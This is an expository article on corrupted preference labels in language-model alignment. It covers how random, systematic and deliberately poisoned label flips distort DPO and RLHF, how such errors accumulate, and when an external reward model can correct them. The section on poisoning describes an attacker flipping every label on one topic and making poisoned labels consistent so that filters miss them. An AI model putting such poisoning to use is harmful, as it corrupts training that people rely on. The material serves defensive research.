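# External Reward Models as a Safeguard Against Corrupted Preference Labels in Language Model Alignment

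## Preference training and the kinds of label corruption

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing, and a later stage of training shapes how it answers people. For that stage, developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which a person, or sometimes another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some of these labels are wrong because the annotator was careless or biased, or because somebody tampered with them. One proposed safeguard is an external reward model, a scoring model trained without the suspect labels. Developers can use it to check the labels or to supply part of the training signal. How much protection it gives depends on how developers use the comparisons in training and what kinds of errors the comparisons contain.

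### From comparisons to a reward model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. The response marked as better is usually written $y_w$, and the other $y_l$. Developers ask annotators to compare responses rather than grade them because comparing is easier. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites controlled experiments suggesting that comparisons are less mentally demanding for annotators than absolute ratings.

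Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how annotators choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, its reward, and that these scores fix the odds of each choice. If two responses to the same prompt have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

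Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. A margin of 0 gives even odds, a margin of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. An annotator who behaves exactly as the model describes will therefore sometimes pick the lower-scored response, which makes it hard to say what counts as an error.

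A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. For a reward model $r_\phi$ that means minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Nothing in this expression distinguishes a careful label from a careless one.

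In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then trains the policy, meaning the language model whose behaviour the developers want to change. The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. A second term holds the policy near a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

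$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the KL-regularized objective. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

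### Removing the separate reward model

The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, that drops the reward model as a separate network. It starts from the fact that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical, so the formula is of little direct use. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

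$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels. What remains is a reward that one can read off the policy itself, the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

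Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that, for a single pair, the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, so it is somewhat more likely to write the rejected response. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the policy gives the two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −45. The implicit reward is then $0.1\times(-40+42)=0.2$ for the preferred response and $0.1\times(-45+40)=-0.5$ for the rejected one. The margin is 0.7, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7)\approx-\log 0.67$, or about 0.40. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −0.7 and the loss about 1.10,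 and the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to undo what the policy has learned.

DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses from the policy during training. But it trains the policy directly on the labels and treats every pair as settled, which is a weakness when labels are unreliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that DPO typically treats a pair that split the annotators exactly like one they agreed on unanimously.

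### What makes a label corrupted

A preference label is corrupted when it does not reflect the judgment developers want training to capture. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) gives a clear example from HH-RLHF, a large set of dialogues labeled by crowd workers and released by Anthropic in 2022. A user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks what else the assistant would recommend. One response keeps discussing board games, and the other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The dataset labels the board-game response as better.

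This corrupted label is a flip, meaning that it reverses the true order of the pair. Not every corrupted label is a flip. Yeh and colleagues also found pairs in which both responses gave harmful advice, so there was no true order to reverse. The annotators had no option to mark both as bad and had to pick one at random.

A more exact definition needs some assumption about what the truth is, and researchers have made different ones. Gao and colleagues assume a gold reward model and count a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the order of the gold scores. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, posit a hidden error-free label for each pair, which the recorded label either matches or does not. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, divide annotation into two stages. The annotator first chooses as the Bradley-Terry model describes, preferring a given response with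 probability $p$. Some outside factor then reverses the choice with probability $\varepsilon$, which may differ from pair to pair. The probability that the dataset records a preference for that response is therefore

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

These definitions give different results on close pairs. When two responses' scores differ by 0.2, a faithful Bradley-Terry annotator picks the lower-scored one 45% of the time. All of those labels are noise under Gao and colleagues' definition, but none are under Xu and colleagues' definition. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a dataset and still report very different noise rates.

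The two-stage formula is useful for another reason. A little algebra turns it into

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, corruption moves the recorded preference towards even odds but does not reverse it. At one half the label carries no information, and above one half the recorded preference is reversed. The kinds of corruption differ mainly in how $\varepsilon$ varies from pair to pair.

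### Four kinds of corruption

In the simplest case, labels flip at random with the same probability $\varepsilon$ for every pair. Slips of attention and mistaken clicks roughly fit this pattern. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call such data $\varepsilon$-mislabeled. Experimenters like this kind of noise because it is easy to create. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the two responses in each pair of a standard dataset independently, at rates from 0 to 30%. A flip rate of 20% makes a true 73% preference look like a 64% one, but the correct order is still recoverable with enough pairs. Loss functions that correct for a known noise rate rely on this uniform rate. Xu and colleagues consider the assumption of a uniform rate ungrounded in practice, since it makes the chance of an error independent of what the annotator is reading.

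Annotators more plausibly make mistakes when the choice is hard. In Im and Li's second model, called $\omega$-uncertain, the label is correct with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true margin and $\omega$ the degree of uncertainty. With $\omega=1$, a pair with a margin of 0.5 is mislabeled 38% of the time and a pair with a margin of 3 only 5% of the time. Raising $\omega$ to 2 changes these rates to 44% and 18%. Gao and colleagues simulate this kind of noise and also a judge whose scores contain random errors, which is a reasonable approximation of an imperfect reward model. The judge's labeling errors also occur mostly on pairs with small margins.

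*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a close pair. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. The average margin between them across the paper's reward models was 0.0027. To imitate this pattern in real data, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) scored HH-RLHF pairs with a trained reward model and made label flips more likely where the two scores were similar, with average flip rates of 20% and 40%. In all these simulations, a wrong label is never more likely than a right one on any pair, so the labels still favour the true order on average, even if only slightly.

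Systematic corruption offers no such assurance, because the errors depend on some feature of the responses or prompts. If annotators prefer longer responses, their labels will be mostly right when the longer response is better but may be mostly wrong when the shorter one is. On the latter pairs $\varepsilon$ can exceed one half, and collecting more labels from the same annotators only reinforces the error. The overall noise rate can still look harmless. If the shorter response is better in 10% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 80% of those and no others, the noise rate is only 8%, but every error favors the longer response.

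According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models learned from human feedback often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. Hosking (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used language models to generate outputs of varying assertiveness, and found that assertive wording skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a related problem, confidence bias, in which annotators prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Length sometimes does make an answer better, so a preference for it counts as corruption only where it departs from the judgment the developers wanted.

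In deliberate poisoning, an attacker chooses which labels are wrong. The attacker might alter stored annotations, as Xu and colleagues suggest, or sign up as an annotator and answer dishonestly. Either way, the attacker can set $\varepsilon$ to 1 on the pairs that matter to the attack and leave the rest untouched. If a topic makes up 1% of the data, reversing every pair on it adds only one percentage point to the overall noise rate, but the policy then trains only on reversed labels for that topic. Poisoned labels can also be hard to spot, because an attacker can make them consistent with one another. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that discards labels that conflict with those of similar responses, but they concede that it may fail against an adversary whose errors imitate genuine patterns.

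### Disagreement that is not corruption

Two annotators can label the same pair differently without either making a mistake, even though their labels cannot both match a single true order. Such disagreements are common. The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons, each rated on a five-point scale by two crowd workers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a forced choice between two answers, but it would still be very odd to conclude that the experts made mistakes on about half the items.

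*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls such differences human label variation and argues that discarding them as annotation error throws away the plurality of human values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values. Yeh and colleagues' re-annotation of part of HH-RLHF supports this view. Among the samples on which their annotators agreed least, they attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. If developers treat every minority vote as an error, they will overwrite minority preferences.

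It is also possible to read too much into disagreement between labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded choices express no preference at all. It draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Its taxonomy separates genuine preferences from responses with no opinion behind them, preferences that people assemble on the spot from whatever seems salient, and artifacts of how the question was asked.

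As a practical test, they suggest checking whether a person gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Across two datasets, they found that inconsistencies leaned in particular directions and did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

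An annotator can pass a self-consistency test and still mislabel pairs, for example by always reading "helpful" as "informative" when the developers meant "actionable". Other evidence may help a little. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the responses, and suggests treating abnormally fast reading as a sign of poor quality and repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence. But the developers still have to decide whose judgment the training should capture, because no measurement of annotators can determine that. Until they do, the line between disagreement and corruption is undefined.

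### Measured noise rates

Researchers cannot count corrupted labels with certainty because no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, acknowledges this and ranks the methods by the quality of the models trained on the cleaned data. Published noise rates are better read as measures of how often labels disagree with a chosen standard.

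Pan and colleagues' estimates of label error are among the lowest. They put it at 6.09% for UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with both human and model labels. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions confidently contradict it, so it detects labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. If the model that rated UltraFeedback consistently favored longer responses, a classifier would learn that preference too, and Cleanlab would be unlikely to flag the affected labels. Pan and colleagues also model ratings of single responses, not choices between two, so 6% is not strictly the share of reversed pairs.

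At the other end, Cao and colleagues repeat an estimate that 20 to 40% of pairs in modern alignment datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Gao and colleagues compiled this range from earlier work. Only one row of their table covers human annotators, who were crowd workers on a chatbot benchmark and made noisy choices 19 to 37% of the time. The other rows give error rates for AI judges and reward models, such as 22% for an AI judge on summaries of Reddit posts and 34.8% for a reward model on web-based question answering. Researchers usually measure such errors against human labels, so the range mostly reflects how often models fail to match people, and it is not clear that it tells us much about how often people are wrong.

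Several groups have measured label quality in HH-RLHF, and their work shows how much the choice of measure matters. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset's labels, each in a different random order, and looked for pairs where the models' average margin contradicted the training label. Yeh and colleagues used eight external reward models, and Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab. Wang and colleagues also quote an older comparison, in which the crowd workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed about 63% of the time.

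| Yardstick for HH-RLHF labels | Conflict with the labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin of ten reward models trained on the same labels | about 25% of pairs | Wang and colleagues |
| Eight outside reward models | no agreement on 7.11%, low agreement on 18.66% | Yeh and colleagues |
| Cleanlab | 38.97% of samples | Pan and colleagues |
| Anthropic's researchers | about 37% of choices | quoted by Wang and colleagues |

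The Cleanlab figure may be inflated. A response that lost to a better one is not necessarily bad, so a classifier that scores responses one at a time will fail to predict many of the labels. The 37% figure from the comparison with researchers depends on treating the researchers as infallible. If researchers and crowd workers instead err independently and at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, and 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24.5% each. On the same assumption, the 72.6% agreement that Wang and colleagues quote for OpenAI's labelers would imply an error rate of about 16%.

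Some of these conflicts are surely real label errors. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel validation data and compared its choices with the original labels. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs whose labels the ten reward models supported most strongly, but on only 16.4% of the 500 they contradicted most strongly. Near a margin of zero, it agreed 54.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to replace the labels of HH-RLHF. They asked it about each pair four times, accepted a verdict that came up at least three times, and set aside two-two splits as vague. This separates doubtful pairs from reversed ones. But GPT-4 and a reward model may share preferences that people don't have, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of label errors than it seems.

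Newer judges still disagree with one another. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 yes-or-no criteria for answers to health questions, a more constrained task than choosing between two responses. Each pair of models agreed on 84.4% to 90.8% of the criteria. Judges that disagree on 9% to 16% of a dataset's items could report noise rates that differ by as many percentage points, which is more than the entire 6% rate reported for UltraFeedback.

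## How wrong labels mislead the policy and how errors accumulate

When a dataset has many labels for the same comparison, DPO averages them, which limits the harm from wrong labels, although the policy still learns weaker preferences than it should. Most datasets have only one label per comparison, so much less averaging happens, and a policy that has learned from wrong labels can make its later training worse.

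### The margin DPO learns from noisy labels

Suppose a very large number of annotators compare two responses, A and B, and 90% of them prefer A. If 20% of the labels then flip at random, the share of labels favoring A falls to 74% ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$).

Write $\tilde p$ for the recorded share and $u$ for the policy's implicit margin in favor of A. The average DPO loss on this pair is

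$$-\tilde p\,\log\sigma(u)-(1-\tilde p)\,\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-\tilde p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(u)=\tilde p$. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, solve this for the margin:

$$u^*=\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

Clean labels would give a margin of $\log(0.90/0.10)=2.20$, while the noisy ones give $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. The margin is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing A rather than B. With $\beta=0.5$, that factor would be 81 with clean labels, but it is 8 with noisy ones. RLHF has the same problem when it trains the reward model, before it trains the policy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proves that a separate reward model trained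 on noisy labels converges to the same shrunken margin.

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels preserves the order of the two responses but limits the margin between them. Even if every annotator preferred A, the margin would be only $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. For a 99% preference, the margin falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while for a 55% preference it falls only from 0.20 to 0.12. The margin therefore shrinks most for near-unanimous preferences, which developers would hope to see on dangerous requests.

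The order is preserved only because these flips are equally likely in both directions. Qu and colleagues also allow a different flip rate for each direction, in which case far fewer wrong labels can reverse the order of a pair. Suppose that 60% of careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers, and that a bias towards length flips 40% of those votes but none of the votes for the longer answer. The dataset then records only 36% for the shorter answer. Although just 24% of the labels are wrong, the margin moves from 0.41 to −0.58, and the policy learns to prefer the worse answer.

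### How hard a wrong label pulls

Training approaches these margins in small steps, and the size of each step depends on how far the policy disagrees with the label. Let $\Delta$ be the margin in favor of the label, which is negative when the policy ranks the pair the other way. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$, so the pair is weighted by the slope's magnitude, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, in the update. This weight rises from near 0 when the policy strongly agrees with the label to near 1 when it strongly disagrees.

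If a policy has correctly learned a margin of 2 on a pair, a correct label has $\Delta=2$ and a weight of 0.12. A flipped label has $\Delta=-2$ and a weight of 0.88, which is $e^2$, or about seven, times as large. At a margin of 4, the ratio would be $e^4$, or about 55. If 10% of the labels on pairs with a margin of 2 are flipped, they supply 45% of the total weight. At 12%, they cancel the correct labels and the margin stops growing.

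This weighting makes sense when the labels are right, since a policy has most to learn from the pairs it ranks wrongly. *Unbiased Alignment* points out that mislabeled pairs are often among them. But a large weight does not always correct the ranking. *FocalPO* (2025) cites earlier research in which DPO failed to correct the pairs that a model ranked wrongly, even though its loss emphasizes them. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked margins during DPO training on data with majority and minority opinions. The margins on majority preferences rose, while those on minority preferences stayed negative and got worse. A likely reason is that all pairs update the same network, so the updates from many common labels outweigh those from a rare one. This protects the policy from scattered flipped labels, but it also means that correct labels will be overridden wherever they are in the minority.

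### Margins without a limit

The figure of 1.05 assumed many labels for one pair. With a single label, the recorded preference is 100% for whichever response the annotator marked, and the formula gives an infinite best margin. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that DPO pushes every margin towards infinity in a simplified setting, whatever the value of $\beta$. In that setting, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. A larger margin always lowers the loss, which is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10.

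The policy ends up fitting a flipped pair completely, just as it fits a correctly labeled one. At the optimum, the probability of every rejected response must reach zero, but the preferred responses only need to keep some probability above zero. A flipped pair therefore eliminates the better response. The policy need not even favor the worse one, because almost all of its probability can move to text that appears nowhere in the training data.

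The penalty for leaving the reference policy does not prevent this. Fisch and colleagues show that its strength, $\beta$, changes how quickly training reaches the degenerate solution but not the solution itself. Gao and colleagues had already found that raising $\beta$ did not protect against noisy labels and did harm in some of their summarization runs. They also found that more dropout, another common form of regularization, hurt performance significantly. As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation, in which the policy imitates the finite margins of a reward model.

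Real policies share parameters between responses, and developers usually stop training long before the loss approaches zero. Im and Li analyze training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and find that the policy can still generalize well despite flipped labels. The result on unbounded margins is best read as describing what DPO tends toward as training continues. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the noise a policy has absorbed by the time training stops.

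### Noise rates and the quality of the trained policy

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how label noise affects a policy by training T5-Large (770 million parameters) on summarization and dialogue, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses, grouped them into four pairs, and labeled the pairs with a chosen amount of noise. They then measured the trained policy's win rate against its starting point, as scored by the gold model. Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the policy still won more than half of its comparisons, but with random labels it won less than half.

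The noisy margin helps explain this curve. At a flip rate of 45%, a unanimous preference still produces a margin of 0.20 in the right direction, but chance variation in a finite dataset can outweigh such a small margin. In Im and Li's theory, the number of examples needed for reliable learning grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ when the responses are hard to tell apart. Compared with clean data, that is about 3 times as many examples at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

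Im and Li also trained Llama models on statements that express or reject a behavior. Accuracy withstood more noise on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together. Of the three models compared, the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model was the most robust and the 3-billion-parameter model was the least.

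Several experiments from 2026 measure plain DPO under label noise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares each policy with one trained on clean labels, so a score of 50 means no damage. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares its policies with the model before preference training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports reward accuracy, the percentage of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and compares random label flips with flips that depend on length.

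| Experiment with plain DPO | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, win rate, random flips | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Fu and Xue, win rate after one round, random flips | 58.2 | 56.8 | – | 53.0 | – |
| *Learning Where It Matters*, accuracy, random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| *Learning Where It Matters*, accuracy, length-dependent flips | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

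The results with random flips agree with the early finding that moderate noise does limited damage, although Luo and colleagues found a steeper decline. Their comparison is stricter, and they trained for two passes over the data, which gives the policy more time to fit the flipped labels. These policies have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger models.

The last row is much more worrying. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% according to length lowered it by almost twelve. The later values in that row go up and down, so the measurements are probably uncertain by a few points, but that is too little to explain the gap. Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type does not, but all three noise types they tested left the correct label more likely than the wrong one on every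 pair. That is not true of length-dependent flips. When 40% of labels were flipped this way, even Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, fell to 44.9% accuracy, which is worse than guessing and worse than plain DPO.

### Three routes of error accumulation

So far the wrong labels have been a fixed part of the dataset, but a model that has learned them can cause further wrong training signals. This error accumulation can happen when the model memorizes flipped labels, when it trains over repeated rounds, or when the policy judges its own labels.

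Memorization makes existing wrong labels harder to find. Before the policy has fitted a flipped label, the label contradicts what the policy has learned from similar pairs, and a check could use that contradiction to find it. Once the policy has fitted the label, the contradiction disappears and the pair looks like any other well-learned pair. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training data, and they memorized the wrong answers faster than the right ones, especially when wrong answers were rare. Arithmetic is very different from preference data, but in Luo and colleagues' experiments on preference data, a second pass made suspicious labels easier to identify, so two passes had evidently not hidden the flips.

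Iterative training can pass errors from one round to the next. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses after each round, a judge labels them, and the latest policy becomes the reference policy for the next round. The penalty then keeps the policy close to its latest version, including that version's errors, rather than to the original model. Implicit margins therefore add up across rounds. If each round adds the mistaken margin of −0.58 from the length example, the total after three rounds is about −1.7.

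Fu and Xue ran three such rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped a fixed share of the labels in each. Without flips, the win rate over the starting model rose each round, from 58.2% to 62.0% to 63.9%. With 30% of the labels flipped, it rose from 53.0% to 55.4%, then fell to 53.2%. With 70% flipped, it fell each round, from 49.2% to 46.7% to 42.8%.

It is less clear how much of the decline comes from inherited errors. An outside reward model labeled the new responses, and the researchers flipped some of the labels anew each round, so the policy's mistakes never produced a wrong label. Fu and Xue's remedy used a weighted average of all earlier policies as the reference. This raised the third-round win rate by 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 6.9 points with none flipped, so most of the benefit must come from something other than stopping the spread of label errors.

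Errors can also accumulate when developers use the policy's implicit reward to decide which labels to believe. *PLC-DPO*, for example, compares the policy's margin on each pair with the recent average. If the margin supports the label, training proceeds as usual, and if it strongly contradicts the label, the method gives more weight to the reversed order. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that early errors may reinforce themselves, so it starts with a warm-up period of ordinary DPO and holds back corrections that look uncertain. When the researchers removed both safeguards, the average win rate against plain DPO fell from 58.97% to 48.93%, so self-correction became slightly worse than no correction.

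The policy's margin carries some information about which labels are wrong. With 20% random flips, PLC-DPO ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. However, Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections in their own runs were spread evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. PLC-DPO still produced a better policy than plain DPO, even on data with no added flips, which suggests that part of its benefit has little to do with finding wrong labels. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives examples from HH-RLHF that also cast doubt on the implicit margin as a measure of label quality.

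Xu and colleagues found that their model of which labels had flipped needed a warm-up before it could usefully guide the policy, but the policy trains on unchecked labels during that time. *CompassDPO* (2026), another method that relies on the policy's margins, performed worse when the flips were concentrated in the warm-up than when they were spread through training, although it still beat plain DPO. A longer warm-up makes the policy a stronger signal of which labels are correct, but that signal will be wrong if the labels are systematically wrong.

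### When most labels of one kind are wrong

In a simplified example, careful readers would all agree on the better response in each of 1,000 pairs from one class of prompts, such as questions that call for a short answer. If a bias towards length has reversed 700 of the labels, the better response wins only 30% of the recorded comparisons. During the warm-up, the policy therefore learns a margin of $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$ and prefers the worse response.

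Now the policy filters its own data and discards every label that contradicts its margin. This keeps the 700 reversed labels, which all agree with the policy, and removes the 300 correct ones. In the next stage of training, every remaining label is wrong, so there are no correct labels to keep the mistaken margin from growing. Reversing suspicious labels instead of discarding them would do no better, since it would turn the 300 correct labels into 300 more wrong ones.

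The usual training statistics would not reveal the problem. Agreement between the policy and the labels rises from 70% to 100%, and the average loss falls from 0.61 towards zero. The noise rate of the whole dataset may also fall. For example, if this class makes up 5% of the dataset, 10% of the labels elsewhere are flipped, and the filter works perfectly on the other classes, the noise rate drops from 13% to about 4%, and 86% of the discarded labels were wrong. But all the remaining errors are in the class where the policy has learned the opposite of what people want.

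A better filter could not fix this if it had only the labels to go on. Suppose that 66% of the labels in some class favor one type of response. This could mean that 90% of people prefer that type and 30% of the labels are flips. It could equally mean that only 10% of people prefer it and 70% of the labels are flips:

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1\;=\;0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.9\;=\;0.66$$

More labels from the same source would make the 66% estimate more precise but would never show which explanation is right. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, every label has a reliability between 0 and 1, and reversing all the labels while replacing each reliability $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Their method chooses between the two solutions by adding a penalty for every label it treats as unreliable. In effect, it assumes that most labels are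 right, which no amount of data can test. Collaborative reward modeling, in which two reward models check each other's data, has the same ambiguity if both models learned from the suspect labels.

Even a minority of wrong labels can mislead the policy if they follow a simple rule. A bias towards length can make every label fit the rule that longer is better, even though nine in ten are correct, so that no label contradicts another. Luo and colleagues concede that such flips can mislead the initial fit, and that their method then stays close to the wrong answer. In their simulations, the method closed about half of the gap between plain DPO and training on the true labels when flips were random, but only 28% when flips followed an irrelevant feature.

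A policy may still apply what it learned from correct labels on other prompts to the corrupted class, if that class resembles those prompts closely enough. Otherwise the missing information has to come from outside the suspect labels, for example from trusted annotations of the same class or from a reward model trained on other data.

Even perfect outside information would not reveal every flip. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true margin $u$ of a pair and sees one label that is as likely to be flipped as not. Their best guess about whether it is flipped will still be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|u|})$, which is 38% at a margin of 0.5, 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. Flips on close pairs are therefore the hardest to detect, but they do the least harm because the two responses are almost equally good.

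## What makes a reward model independent of the corrupted labels

Developers bring in an external reward model to supply the information that the suspect labels lack. The argument that this limits error accumulation has four premises:

Premise 1: The reward model's errors do not stem from the suspect labels.

Premise 2: The reward model ranks the pairs in question accurately enough.

Premise 3: Its signal reaches the policy intact.

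Premise 4: The policy does not exploit the reward model's own flaws.

The signal from an independent reward model does not repeat the mistakes in the corrupted labels, so training with it corrects some of the errors and keeps others from building up.

The argument depends on all four conditions. A coin toss would be independent of the labels, but it would rank pairs no better than chance. Even an accurate and independent model would help little if the training method used it only where the policy already agreed with it, or if the policy learned to write responses that the model overrates.

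Whether a reward model is independent depends on which labels it is compared with. A model trained on GPT-4's ratings may be independent of crowd workers' mistakes and still repeat the mistakes in a dataset that GPT-4 labeled. Independence concerns only errors, since two accurate sources will agree on most pairs because both are right. A reward model is independent of a set of labels if, among pairs of similar difficulty, it is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong than where the label is right.

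### What independence is worth

Suppose that 80% of the labels are right, the reward model ranks 85% of the pairs correctly, and developers keep only the pairs on which the two agree. The quality of the kept data depends heavily on how often the label and the reward model are wrong on the same pair. The table compares independent errors with a case in which both are wrong on 10% of all pairs.

| Share of all pairs | Independent errors | Shared errors |
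|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
| Only the label wrong | 17% | 10% |
| Only the reward model wrong | 12% | 5% |
| **Wrong labels among the kept pairs** | **4%** | **12%** |

With independent errors, the filter cuts the noise rate from 20% to 4%. With shared errors, it leaves three times as much noise, even though neither source is less accurate. The shared errors also make the filter look better, because the reward model now agrees with 85% of the labels instead of 71%. The same 85% agreement could come from labels that are 90% right and a reward model that is 93.75% right, with independent errors, and then fewer than 1% of the kept labels would be wrong.

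When errors are independent, the log-odds of being right simply add up. If the labels have accuracy $a$ and the reward model has accuracy $b$, the accuracy $k$ of the kept labels satisfies

$$\log\frac{k}{1-k}=\log\frac{a}{1-a}+\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

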